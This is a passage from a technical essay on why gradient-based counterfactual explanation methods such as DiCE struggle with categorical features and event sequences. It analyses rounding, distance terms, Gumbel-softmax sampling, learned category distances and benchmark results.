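C-CHVAE also counts against the explanation that rounding undoes gradient steps on categorical features. It samples points in the latent space instead of taking gradient steps, yet about two thirds of its changes on Adult are to numerical features, which make up only about a third of the table's features.

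Part of the apparent bias arises because the count includes any change in a number, however small, whereas a small movement towards another category is rounded away. C-CHVAE changed almost every numerical feature on all five datasets, but its numerical changes were on average the smallest of all the methods. A generative model seldom reproduces a number exactly, so it may alter an age slightly even if the search did not need to change it. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) suspected the same cause when REVISE changed many features by small amounts in *CARLA*, their library and benchmark of counterfactual methods.

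This can't explain DiCE's results on Adult, where its numerical changes added up to 2.93 standard deviations per counterfactual, the largest total of any method. DiCE's default settings could favour numerical features even without rounding at every step. Adam's first steps move each column by about 0.05, regardless of the size of its gradient. After nine steps, income can have moved by 45 per cent of its range, and the model receives that full change. A contract feature that started at (1, 0) has reached only (0.55, 0.45) and still rounds to the old contract. If the decision changes before the tenth step, the rounded copy differs from the original only in its numerical features.

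A method may also favor a numerical feature because changing it is the most effective way to reduce the loss, whatever the feature's type. Panagiotou and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by averaging each one's contribution over many combinations of the others. On the Adult dataset, it showed that education and occupation could raise the predicted income, while capital gains helped only at their highest values. They therefore expected a good method to change education or occupation, or to make moderate changes to age and working hours. But SHAP explains the model's current predictions and doesn't identify the smallest change that reverses one. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, for example, found that the older methods ignored a less influential feature because changing a borrower's FICO credit score quickly reversed the decision.

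A test that separates a preference for effective features from a bias against categorical ones would need a model in which a categorical feature and a numerical feature have equal influence. None of the five datasets guarantees that.

### What does it cost to change a category?

Even with a perfect optimiser, the distance term can favour changes to one type of feature. If a loss covers both categorical and numerical features, its designer has to decide how large a move from temporary to permanent work is relative to earning £10,000 more, and there is no natural scale for comparing the two.

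As described earlier, DiCE's code sums the absolute changes in all the columns, so a change of category adds 2 to the total. By default, it divides each numerical change by the column's median absolute deviation (MAD), so any numerical change of less than two MADs adds less than a change of category. In the earlier income example, the MAD was £10,000, so a rise of £15,000 adds 1.5. If either that rise or a permanent contract would secure the loan, the loss is lower for the rise, even if the applicant could get the contract tomorrow.

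The scale doesn't always make numeric changes count less than categorical ones. If most people work close to 40 hours a week and the MAD is 3 hours, moving from 40 to 50 hours counts as 3.3, more than a change of occupation. Users can also replace the default weights with their own.

In the paper, unlike in the code, Mothilal and colleagues average numerical changes over the numerical features and count changed categories as a share of the categorical features. COMPAS has one numerical feature and four categorical ones, so a change of one MAD in prior offences gives a distance of 1 and a changed category gives 0.25. If the two distances are added, changing a category adds as much distance as a quarter of a MAD, compared with two MADs in the code. Category changes would therefore add little distance under this definition, but as discussed earlier, gradient descent can't use a yes-or-no count.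 Mothilal and colleagues chose the simple count over distances based on how common each category is, because frequency may not reflect how hard a change is to make. For example, a university degree is hard to obtain however common degrees are in the data.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of a binary feature treated as a number, such as race in Wachter's law school data, is zero whenever one value is more common than the other. For the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the median is 0, so the absolute deviations are the same five numbers and their median is also 0. The distance then requires a division by zero. The MAD of capital gains in the Adult data is also zero, because most people report none. A program has to substitute some other number. If it used 1 and capital gains were scaled from 0 to 1, even the largest possible change in them would add only half as much to the distance as a change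 of occupation.

Such penalties probably don't explain most of the 94 per cent, because TABCF penalises a change of category more than DiCE does and still changes far more categories on Adult. DiCE multiplies the distance by 0.5 and divides it by the number of columns, so in a table with $n$ columns a complete change of category adds only $1/n$ to the loss, or 0.034 in the 29-column version of Adult. TABCF's loss also adds up absolute changes, but with a weight of 1 and without dividing by the number of columns, so a change of category adds 2. Its numerical features lie between 0 and 1, so changing one adds at most 1.

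Benchmarks also need a distance for mixed data, but they can count mismatched categories because they only score finished counterfactuals. Furman and colleagues combine the Euclidean distance between numerical features with the number of changed categories, weighting each part by the number of features of that type. A method that minimises DiCE's distance may therefore score poorly on theirs even if its search succeeds.

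### Which version of DiCE was tested?

DiCE is now a library of several search algorithms. It uses random sampling by default and offers gradient search only for TensorFlow and PyTorch models, so a study that reports results for "DiCE" may not have used gradients. For example, *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) tests the genetic algorithm version of DiCE. Another explanation library, humancompatible.explain, uses random sampling under the name DiCE.

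This matters for the 94 per cent because Panagiotou and colleagues say they took the other methods from CARLA. Pawelczyk and colleagues list CARLA's version of DiCE as gradient-based, but their timings suggest that it isn't. On a laptop processor, DiCE averaged 0.13 seconds per input on Adult for both the neural network and the logistic regression. With DiCE's default minimum of 500 steps, a gradient search would have to complete each step in about a quarter of a millisecond. Random sampling would explain the speed more easily. If CARLA's version does sample at random, its results can't show that gradient descent avoids categories.

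The 94 per cent doesn't look like a result of random sampling, though. DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* describes the method as sampling features independently at random. A sampler that changed three of the four numerical features in Adult would probably also change several of the eight categorical ones, but the counterfactuals changed an average of only 0.16 of them. The installation instructions for TABCF set up DiCE and CARLA from separate local folders, and its developers note that they altered some of the code they used. They may well have run DiCE's gradient search directly.

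The figure most likely comes from a gradient search, perhaps one changed to round after every step, as their explanation assumes. If so, it shows how strongly such a search can avoid categorical features on one dataset, but not how often DiCE does so with its standard settings.

The two studies also differ in the number of counterfactuals requested. The test by Panagiotou and colleagues scores one counterfactual per input, and DiCE sets its diversity term to zero when a user asks for only one. Mothilal and colleagues found that gradient searches without this term produced almost no variety in categories on Adult. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to, because DiCE can find many counterfactuals with different categories when the loss includes the diversity term and still change mostly numbers when it searches for only one.

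### Other benchmarks

In CARLA's benchmark, DiCE succeeded on every input from Adult, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit. There is doubt about which algorithm ran, and the test also made categorical features easier to handle than they are in practice. Several methods could handle only binary features, so Pawelczyk and colleagues reduced each categorical feature in Adult to two values, the most common one and everything else, such as "US" and "Non-US". A search therefore had only two options per categorical feature and never had to choose among seven occupations.

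The success rates of gradient methods may also include counterfactuals with impossible categories, because a counterfactual counts as a success if it changes the model's decision. A method called CEM scored 100 per cent on the Adult dataset, although the same study lists it as unable to handle categorical features, so at least some of its counterfactuals may have contained fractions of a category.

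Wachter's method had the clearest failures. With CARLA's neural networks, it succeeded on 50 per cent of inputs from Adult and 66 per cent from COMPAS, but with logistic regression it succeeded on all of them. This fits the earlier point that slopes are reliable in a linear model but may mislead in a network, although the benchmark didn't test that explanation. Panagiotou and colleagues also used CARLA's implementation of Wachter's method on Adult, but with a different network and unreduced categories, and reported 99 per cent success. The method's failure rate is therefore of little use unless the model and encoding are also reported.

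In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) point out that CARLA has no systematic check that its versions of the methods reproduce the original results. Their benchmark contains 27 methods, and for each they retest the main claims of the original study.

Some recent high validity scores are not evidence that these methods handle categories well. In *DASH* (2026), both DiCE and Wachter's method reached a validity of 99 to 100 per cent on networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers, but the tests used HELOC, a credit dataset with only numerical features. The benchmark by Furman and colleagues also includes HELOC, and four of the seven classification datasets in its main comparison are purely numerical. Most methods for explaining single predictions reached perfect validity there. The other three datasets contain categories, but a search that returns nothing lowers a separate coverage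 score and leaves the validity score unchanged.

Averages for distance and sparsity have a similar weakness. *DASH* warns that these averages cover an easier set of inputs when a method has low validity, and it also compares methods on the inputs that both could solve. Without such a comparison, a method that fails whenever a category has to change could look better than one that finds the more distant counterfactual.

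## What more goes wrong when the input is a sequence of events?

Each event in a trace is a categorical feature, so the rounding problem can arise at every position. The order of the events, their number and the links between them add further problems. The number of events varies, so one trace may have four and another forty, whereas every row of a table has the same columns.

Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge*, describe a bank customer called Bob, who applies for a loan but forgets to answer an email about missing information. After 30 days the bank sends a reminder, and only then does he provide the information. The bank rejects his application. One of their counterfactuals for Bob is to answer the first email at once and then review his application. A simplified version of his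 case might have four events:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| create application | receive reminder | provide missing information | review application |

Suppose the model predicts a rejection for A, B, C, D but a loan offer for A, C, D. Then the counterfactual Bob needs is his own trace without B, the reminder.

### No slope for adding or removing an event

With one-hot encoding and no padding, Bob's trace has four positions with four entries each, so its gradient has 16 slopes. These slopes can lead the search to replace the reminder with another event, but not to add or remove a position. Recurrent networks have the same limitation, even though they read one event at a time and accept traces of any length. Such a network can score A, C, D, but its gradient at A, B, C, D has no direction that leads to the shorter trace.

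The search can delete the last event of a trace by turning it into padding, or add an event at the end by replacing the first padding symbol. This works less well in the middle. If the second event in A, B, C, D becomes padding, the input is A, pad, C, D. A network trained only on traces with padding at the end may give this input an arbitrary score. The program could close the gap afterwards, but A, C, D, pad is a different vector, and the model may predict a different outcome for it. Some networks skip padding wherever it occurs, which makes the two inputs equivalent. But a position is either skipped or not, so the gradient at a position that is 40 per cent padding doesn't show how skipping it would change the prediction.

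### Deleting one event changes three positions

To delete the reminder properly, the search has to move every later event one place to the left:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | C | D |
| Without the reminder | A | C | D | pad |

Positions 2, 3 and 4 all change. At each, one entry falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, which adds 2 to the squared Euclidean distance. The total is 6, so the distance is √6, or about 2.45. The edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, is only 1.

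This matters because the distance term in the loss decides which counterfactual the search prefers. Suppose that any trace without a reminder gets the loan:

| Counterfactual | Edit distance | Positions changed | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 1 | 3 | 2.45 |
| A, C, C, D | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| A, C, C, C | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

The first two are equally close to Bob's trace by edit distance, but A, C, C, D is much closer by Euclidean distance, so the search would favour telling Bob to provide the same information twice. Even A, C, C, C, which also replaces the review, is closer than the deletion by this measure.

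The mismatch grows with the length of the trace. If no two neighbouring events are the same, deleting the second of 35 events changes 34 positions and gives a Euclidean distance of 8.2. Repeated events reduce the mismatch. For example, deleting one B from A, B, B, B changes only the last position.

The three changes also have to happen together, but DiCE's loss has no term that enforces this. Halfway through the deletion, position 2 is a mixture of B and C, position 3 of C and D, and position 4 of D and padding. Each can round to its old or new value, which makes eight possible traces. One is the original, one is the counterfactual, and the other six include A, C, D, D, in which Bob reviews his application twice, and A, B, C, which keeps the reminder but loses the review.

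Slopes can still help to find deletions by treating each deletion as a chain of replacements. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this method to look for small changes to a text that mislead a classifier. When a character is deleted, each later character moves one place to the left and replaces the one before it, so the method adds up the slopes for all these replacements. It then divides the sum by √(2N), where N is the number of replacements, to correct for the greater length of the move. For Bob's deletion N is 3, so the divisor is √6, the Euclidean distance calculated above. An insertion works the same way, except that later characters move to the right, so it needs at least one free padding place at the end.

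This method can rank all possible deletions and insertions with a single gradient computation. But the program has to list these edits and shift the characters, because ordinary gradient descent does neither. The ranking is only an estimate, because it uses gradients at the original text to predict the effect of fully replacing several characters.

### Can the loss use edit distance instead?

Edit distance would treat Bob's deletion as the small change it is. Ofitserov, Tsvetkov and Nazarov (2019), in *Soft edit distance for differentiable comparison of symbolic sequences*, write it as

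$$ED(x_1,x_2)=\min_{x_1',\,x_2'}\bigl(d_H(x_1',x_2')+(L_1-l)+(L_2-l)\bigr)$$

Here $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lengths of the two sequences. The minimum runs over all ways of dropping events from each sequence so that the remaining parts, $x_1'$ and $x_2'$, have the same length $l$. The Hamming distance $d_H$ counts the positions at which these parts differ. In Bob's case, dropping B from the original leaves A, C, D on both sides. There are no mismatches, so the distance is 0 + (4 − 3) + (3 − 3) = 1.

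Like the number of changed features, edit distance is a whole number, so it gives gradient descent no slope. Ofitserov and colleagues replace the minimum with a weighted average over all the alignments, and the count of mismatches with half the sum of the absolute differences between the one-hot vectors. The result has a slope everywhere. On random strings of DNA letters, its $R^2$ with the true edit distance was 0.99 when the average gave most weight to the best alignments, but only 0.49 at the tested setting that favored them least. Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers*, instead estimate the edit distance with a differentiable neural network.

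A better distance term would remove the preference for A, C, C, D, but it wouldn't let the search change the number of positions. Soft edit distance can compare sequences of different lengths, but its slopes are also defined only for positions already in the sequence. When Ofitserov and colleagues used it to find typical sequences for nine groups of proteins, the proteins were between 10 and 20 symbols long, but all nine typical sequences had 15 symbols. Each position also ends up as a mixture of symbols, which they round to the symbol with the largest weight.

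Edit distance also takes longer to compute. *CREATED* (Hundogan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a weighted edit distance in a search without gradients. Because the computing time grows at least with the square of the trace length, most of the paper's experiments exclude traces longer than 25 events.

The two ways of measuring distance can give similar results. *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* reports both for counterfactuals from a gradient search in a latent space. For one log of building permits, the counterfactuals differed from the originals by an average of 41.1 positions and 40.7 edits. If the search had often deleted a single early event, the position count would be far higher than the edit count. The search probably either mostly replaced events or ended so far from the original that shifting the events no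 longer made a difference.

### How many traces are there?

With 20 event types and 10 positions, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³. A computer that tested a million sequences a second would need about four months to test them all.

Real logs can be much larger. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) uses 22 datasets from nine event logs. A building-permit dataset has 396 event types, and a hospital dataset has 251 event types and traces of up to 1,814 events. One-hot encoding would turn each hospital trace into about 455,000 numbers. Those traces average only 152 events, so on average more than 90 per cent of the positions would be padding.

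The number of different sequences that actually occur varies widely between logs. A log of traffic fines has 129,615 traces but only 200 different sequences, so a program could test all 200 and return the closest one with the desired outcome. A log of loan applications has 3,790 different sequences among 4,685 traces. Most of those sequences occur only once, and many other possible ones have probably never occurred.

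Gradient descent handles size well in one respect, because a single backward pass gives the slopes for all 455,000 numbers. A search that tries out edits also works well if the counterfactual is close. A trace with 10 events of 20 possible types has at most 410 neighbours at an edit distance of 1 and roughly 80,000 at a distance of 2. The size of the space becomes a serious obstacle when every valid counterfactual is several edits away.

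### Most combinations break the rules

Suppose the bank's process follows four rules. Each trace begins with the creation of the application, which happens only once. The bank sends at most one reminder. It sends no reminder after the customer has provided the information, and the customer reviews the application only after providing the information. The four activities can fill four positions in 256 ways, but only six of these obey all the rules. Of the 12 traces that differ from Bob's in a single position, two obey all the rules.

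Some categorical values in a table may also be impossible to combine with other features, but in a trace almost every event limits which events can come before or after it. In one of the counterfactuals that Buliga and colleagues show for Bob, he submits his documents before creating the application. Each event is valid on its own, and a model may well predict a loan offer for the sequence.

Often one change makes sense only with another. If Bob provides the information before the reminder, the bank has no reason to send one, so the counterfactual must remove the reminder as well as exchange B and C. In the estate agency example from Buliga and colleagues' 2025 paper, the agency must use the same means of communication throughout a negotiation. The original trace has two phone calls, and changing only one of them to a text message breaks the rule. A search that changes one event at a time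 therefore has to pass through a forbidden trace to reach the permitted one with two text messages.

The slope for an event describes what happens to the score if that event changes and the others stay the same. In a real process, later events would often change too. Yaacov and colleagues describe a patient who dies from a cardiac arrest caused by multi-organ failure. Removing the arrest but keeping the organ failure may reverse the model's prediction, yet the organ failure would still cause an arrest. They therefore let each event depend on all earlier ones, and warn that holding later events fixed can produce a sequence the process could never generate.

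### Events carry other data

An event has a time and usually other attributes, such as who carried it out. Hundogan and colleagues count 21 attributes per event in a log of loan applications and more than 70 in a log of sepsis patients. These attributes have to fit the activity. If the search replaces the reminder with "provide missing information" but leaves the other attributes unchanged, the counterfactual has a bank employee, rather than Bob, providing Bob's information.

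Deleting an event means moving every later event's attributes as well as its activity. If each event in Bob's trace has an activity, a time and a person, up to nine entries change instead of three. Gradient descent can adjust times easily because they are continuous, but it may give the third event an earlier time than the second without changing their positions in the sequence.

Some attributes describe the whole case rather than a single event. In one of Hundogan and colleagues' examples, the requested loan amount of 5,000 is repeated at every event. A gradient search that treats these copies as separate numbers could raise the amount to 7,000 at one event and leave it at 5,000 at the next. Using a single variable for all the copies can prevent this, but someone has to specify which attributes to link.

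### Vectors that match no event

A network with learned embeddings receives each event as a number, say 2 for the reminder, and copies row 2 from its table of vectors. There is no row 2.1, so the score has no slope with respect to the event number. Fursov and colleagues give this as the reason gradient methods can't be applied directly to such inputs.

A program can compute the slope with respect to the copied vector and move that vector instead. But after a step of gradient descent, the new vector almost never matches any in the table. To get a real event back, the program usually picks the one whose vector is nearest. Suppose the table contains these three vectors:

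| Event | Vector |
|---|---|
| receive reminder | (0, 0) |
| provide missing information | (4, 0) |
| cancel application | (2, 1) |

The search starts at the reminder and moves towards "provide missing information". If the model already predicts a loan offer at (1, 0), the search may stop there. The nearest event is still the reminder, so Bob gets his original trace back. This is the same failure as in the contract example. Choosing the nearest event after every small step would make the search stall, as frequent rounding does.

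With embeddings, the program can also return an event that the search wasn't moving towards. If the search stops at (2, 0), halfway between the two events, the nearest vector is (2, 1), and the program returns "cancel application". With one-hot encoding, a move from one category towards another leaves the entry for a third at 0, so rounding can't select it.

Moving embeddings without converting them back can be useful for other purposes. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention earlier work that added noise to word embeddings to train more robust classifiers, without producing real text. But Bob needs to know which event to change, so his embeddings have to be converted back into events.

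### What a search without gradients still faces

Searches that replace whole events don't need gradients or nearest vectors, but they still have to find traces that could occur. *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world* (2020) studies adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that make a model err. It lists the missing gradient and the limits on permitted changes as separate challenges. One of its two attacks uses random sampling, so it doesn't need a gradient, but the sampled sequences must still stay within those limits.

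Experiments with genetic algorithms, which don't use gradients, support this distinction. These algorithms keep a set of candidate traces, combine the best ones and change some of their events at random. In 2025, Buliga and colleagues tested a standard version whose scoring function took the rules of the process into account but didn't enforce them. On average, between 80 and 99 per cent of its counterfactuals obeyed the rules, depending on how many of the activities the rules mentioned. Hundogan and colleagues dropped purely random changes after early tests because the resulting traces often had an estimated probability of zero.

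Some methods that don't use gradients also fix the trace's length. The genetic algorithms that Buliga and colleagues tested in 2025 fill each position of a new trace with an event from the same position in an earlier one, or with a random replacement, so the length never changes. They could not have found A, C, D for Bob unless the encoding included padding. Hundogan and colleagues' algorithm can insert and delete events directly. A gradient search has no such operation unless its designer adds one or runs the search in a space whose points represent traces of different lengths.

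Input size can also be a problem for methods that don't use gradients. Yaacov and colleagues ran KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only a model's predictions, on a neural network for each of their 22 datasets. KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 of them, including all four from the hospital log with the longest traces. It measures the influence of events and doesn't search for counterfactuals, but it processes the same long one-hot vectors.

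## Which encodings let gradient descent keep working?

DiCE's search can produce a contract that is 35 per cent permanent because the model accepts such a mixture as input. Later methods avoid this in three main ways. Some adjust the probability of each category and then sample real categories from those probabilities. Some place the categories on a number line. Others move a point in the latent space of a generative model, which turns the point back into a complete row. None of them fixes every failure described so far.

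### Probabilities instead of mixtures

One can treat the entries 0.65 and 0.35 as probabilities. The program then draws a contract type at random, picking temporary 65% of the time on average, so the model scores only contract types that exist.

In the earlier contract example, the hinge loss is 2 for a temporary contract and 0 for a permanent one. If the permanent contract has probability $p$, the average hinge loss is $2(1-p)$. DiCE's default distance term adds 0.5 for a permanent contract, or $0.5p$ on average. The total is $2-1.5p$, which is lowest at $p=1$, where the contract is always permanent. With mixtures that sum to 1, the total was lowest at one third permanent, which rounds to the temporary contract in the original, refused application.

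The difficulty is getting a slope. A draw is either temporary or permanent, and a tiny change in $p$ almost never changes it. The program could compute the average loss exactly by scoring every combination of categories, but the eight features in Alibi's example have about 1.5 million. The Gumbel-softmax formula offers a cheaper approximation. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* uses it in this form:

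$$\tilde{x}_i=\frac{\exp\bigl((g_i+\log \pi_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\bigl((g_j+\log \pi_j)/\tau\bigr)}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of category $i$, $K$ is the number of categories, and $g_i$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the category with the largest $g_i+\log\pi_i$ would select each category $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. The formula replaces this hard choice with a smooth one, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to a single category.

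Suppose the contract feature has three categories, with probabilities of 0.5 for temporary, 0.3 for permanent and 0.2 for self-employed. In one draw the noise is 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives −0.59, −0.30 and −1.91, so permanent is selected because it has the largest sum, although temporary was more likely. The last column of the table gives the slope of the permanent entry with respect to its own score, $\log\pi_i$.

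| Temperature | Temporary | Permanent | Self-employed | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | almost 0 |

At a temperature of 5, the vector is a nearly even mixture of categories, so the model is again scoring contracts that nobody has. At 0.1, the vector is close to a real contract and still has a useful slope. At 0.01, the slope in this draw is about 0.00000000003, which is too small for gradient descent to use. When two categories nearly tie in a draw at that temperature, the slope can be as high as $1/(4\tau)$, which is 25. A very low temperature therefore produces many draws with almost no slope and a few with a very large one. For this reason, the tabular diffusion method starts with a higher temperature and gradually lowers it.

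Random draws also help when steps are too small to change the category, since a new category can be drawn long before its probability passes one half. They help less when two changes only work together. If a permanent contract and a guarantor each have a probability of 10 per cent, both appear in only one draw in a hundred, and the other 99 don't show that the combination would secure the loan.

### Real categories forward, soft gradients backward

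The straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax passes the model only real categories, never mixtures. Before calling the model, the program sets the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0, so in the draw above the model scores a permanent contract. The program then computes the gradient as if it had passed the soft vector, which is (0.38, 0.51, 0.10) at a temperature of 1, so the search still has a slope to follow.

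However, the resulting gradient is biased, meaning that it is wrong even on average. The two models compared earlier illustrate this. With $t$ as the share of a permanent contract, their logits were

$$\text{logit}_A=-1+4t \qquad\qquad \text{logit}_B=-1-2t+6t^2$$

Both models give a logit of −1 for a temporary contract and 3 for a permanent one. Suppose a permanent contract has a 5 per cent probability and the temperature is 1. Under either model, raising the log-odds of a permanent contract increases the average logit at a rate of 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19. The straight-through gradient, averaged over all draws, is 0.30 for model A and −0.03 for model B. With model B, the search would make a permanent contract less likely, even though that contract would secure the loan.

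Taking more draws would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong slope. The error comes from model B's slope of −2 at a temporary contract, which depends on in-between inputs that never occur in the training data. The straight-through version removes those inputs from the scores but leaves them in the slopes. A lower temperature reduces the bias in this example but makes the gradients vary more from draw to draw.

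### Stopping when a real sample passes

DiCE tests a single rounded copy of each candidate. If the candidate's probabilities are (0.65, 0.35), that copy is always a temporary contract. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) instead draws real categories from the probabilities during the search.

Their aim is to find counterfactuals that remain valid after a lender retrains its model. They approximate the set of nearly equally accurate models by an ellipsoid around the current one, and require the worst model in it to give the desired output. A short formula gives that worst score, so testing a sample is cheap. For tables with both feature types, the procedure works as follows:

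1. The program keeps ordinary values for the numerical features and a set of scores for the categories of each categorical feature. Gumbel-softmax turns these scores into soft vectors, at a temperature that stays fixed.
2. Gradient descent updates both feature types together, and the program restores any feature that must not change or that has left its permitted range.
3. During the search, the program holds the numerical values fixed and draws a real category for each categorical feature.
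4. If at least one such sample passes the test, gradient descent stops. The program then draws a fixed number of further samples in case one of them is better.

Sampling categories addresses the problem of a valid mixture that rounds to an invalid category. If a permanent contract has a probability of 35 per cent, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of ten draws will include it. The chance falls quickly when several features have to change. With three features at 35 per cent each, all three change in only 4 per cent of draws, and the chance that this happens at least once in ten draws is about 35 per cent. The search then has to raise the probabilities further, which again requires useful gradients.

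There is little evidence of how well this works in practice. Turbal and colleagues tested the gradient search on five datasets with continuous features, such as measurements of banknotes and wines. For data with many categories, they used another version of ElliCE, which picks the nearest suitable row from the training data. They show one result of the gradient search on German Credit, for an applicant who wanted 10,127 marks over 48 months. The search proposed 7,073 marks over about 35 months and changed one category, giving the applicant a registered telephone. In an earlier result for the same applicant, with no limits on which features could change, the search raised the number of existing credits from 0 to 0.29. Gumbel-softmax can't prevent such fractions if the program treats a count as a continuous feature.

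*Gradient-based Counterfactual Generation for Sparse and Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) instead changes the update, replacing the usual step for one-hot features with a rule based on the loss. It also selects different subsets of features to change, to give the user several distinct counterfactuals. On six public datasets, the method produced valid and diverse counterfactuals with fewer changed features than earlier methods. Because the method combines the update rule with feature selection, this result doesn't show how much the rule contributes by itself.

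### Distances learned from the data

One-hot encoding places every category at the same distance from every other, so a bachelor's degree is as far from a master's as it is from having left school early. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, Van Looveren and Klaise (2019) estimate distances between categories from data and use them to give each category a number.

The method offers two ways to measure the distances between categories. The first compares the model's predictions for the people in each category. Suppose the model approves 20 per cent of applicants with temporary contracts, 60 per cent of the self-employed and 70 per cent of those with permanent contracts. Self-employment is then close to a permanent contract and far from a temporary one. The second compares people's other features instead. If people with bachelor's and master's degrees have similar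 jobs, ages and working hours, the two degrees are close. The Alibi library, which includes the method, has to sort numerical features into bins before it can make this second comparison.

Multidimensional scaling then places the categories on a line so that the gaps between them match the measured distances as closely as possible. The search moves along this line, and the program converts the current number to the nearest category before it runs the model. In the approval example, the three contracts could sit at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. A candidate that starts at 0.2 becomes self-employed once it passes 0.4 and permanent once it passes 0.65.

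The model therefore never scores a mixture. The program keeps the unrounded number between steps, so small steps can add up. But the model's score is constant between 0.4 and 0.65 and jumps at either end, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and some other part of the loss has to move the candidate.

In this method, that part is the prototype term. A prototype represents inputs that already get another prediction. It is either an average of several nearby examples in a latent space or a single near neighbour from the training data. In the second case, the term added to the loss is

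$$\theta\,\lVert x_0+\delta-\text{proto}\rVert_2^2$$

where $x_0$ is the original input, $\delta$ the change to it and $\theta$ a weight. This term has a slope even where the model has none. Consider again the applicant who needs both a permanent contract and a guarantor. The model's slopes are zero at her current values, but if the prototype is an approved applicant with both, the term pulls her towards both at once.

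Van Looveren and Klaise measured this benefit on medical data with 30 numerical features. The prototype term reduced the average number of gradient steps from 2,752 to 253 and the time from 2.7 to 0.35 seconds. When they removed the prediction loss, the search took 182 steps. Counterfactuals found with prototypes were closer to real examples of the target class than those found without them, but they changed more of the input.

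The evidence for categories consists of illustrations, not measurements. On the Adult data, comparing education levels by their relationship to other features orders them from school dropout to doctorate. In Alibi's version, the levels nearest to a bachelor's degree are a master's and an associate's degree, and the resulting counterfactual recommends more education. Ordering the levels by how common they are would not reflect the amount of education.

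Education levels fit on a line unusually well. Three occupations that are all equally far apart can't keep those distances on a line, because one of them has to sit between the other two. A search from one end to the other must then pass through an occupation that may have nothing to do with either. Distances based on other features also aren't meaningful when those features are unrelated to the category, and Van Looveren and Klaise recommend using the predictions in that case. With two possible outcomes, differences in approval rates fit on a line exactly, but the order describes the average applicant. Self-employment may be worse than a temporary contract for the applicant who wants an explanation, even if it is better on average.

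### Target encoding and FastDCFlow

Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of the training rows that have it. If 30 per cent of people in sales earn more than $50,000, "sales" becomes 0.30. *Model-Based Counterfactual Explanations Incorporating Feature Space Attributes for Tabular Data* (Sumiya and Shouno, 2024) describes FastDCFlow, a method that combines this encoding with a generative model.

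The order of the categories is similar to the one based on the model's predictions, but it comes from the recorded outcomes. More importantly, Sumiya and Shouno also train the classifier on the encoded data. There are still no training rows between two neighbouring codes, but the classifier now takes the codes as points on one scale. If a lender already uses a model trained on one-hot columns, an explanation of a new model trained on target codes may not apply to the old one.

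Target encoding also distorts distance. If nurses and electricians have the same average outcome, they get the same code, so a counterfactual with that code could mean either occupation. If their codes are 0.30 and 0.31, the distance term barely penalizes a change of career. In the paper's motivating example, a high school graduate could more realistically finish college than get a PhD. Target encoding captures this difference only to the extent that income rises with the effort a degree requires.

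FastDCFlow uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that converts a row into a latent vector and can reverse the conversion exactly. Gradient descent trains the network to fit the data and to turn slightly changed latent vectors into nearby rows with better predictions. To explain a decision, the program converts the applicant's row, adds random noise to the latent vector and reverses the conversion. It then replaces each code with the nearest category. Because the program doesn't run a gradient search for each applicant, it can produce 100 counterfactuals in less than a hundredth of a second.

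To test the encoding, Sumiya and Shouno trained one version with one-hot columns and another with target codes. Each version generated 1,000 counterfactuals for each of 500 inputs.

| Dataset | Columns: one-hot / target | Average prediction before: one-hot / target | After, one-hot | After, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30 / 8 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Bank Marketing | 52 / 16 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
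| Churn | 47 / 19 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The study favours target encoding because its predictions varied more between inputs. On Adult, their standard deviation was 0.14, compared with 0.02 for one-hot encoding, and the study takes the smaller spread as a sign that one-hot encoding gives everyone similar counterfactuals. But the one-hot predictions averaged 0.95, which left them little room to vary. One-hot encoding also moved inputs much further towards the desired outcome. On Churn, a dataset of telephone company customers, the average prediction with target encoding stayed below 0.5, the threshold the study used to select its inputs.

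The method's reported validity is 99 per cent on Adult, 97 on Bank Marketing and 93 on Churn, but Sumiya and Shouno count a counterfactual as valid if the prediction improves at all. A counterfactual that raises an applicant's score from 0.14 to 0.45 would count as valid, even though the applicant would still not get the loan.

The comparison with DiCE is also of limited use here. DiCE ran on target-encoded data, so the test didn't involve DiCE's relaxation of one-hot columns. It ran for only 10 iterations, whereas its default minimum is 500.

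### Searching in a latent space

Some methods first train a generative model, often a variational autoencoder (VAE), and then search its latent space separately for each applicant. The VAE's encoder compresses a row into a latent vector, and its decoder turns the vector back into a row. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so that neighbouring vectors usually decode to similar rows.

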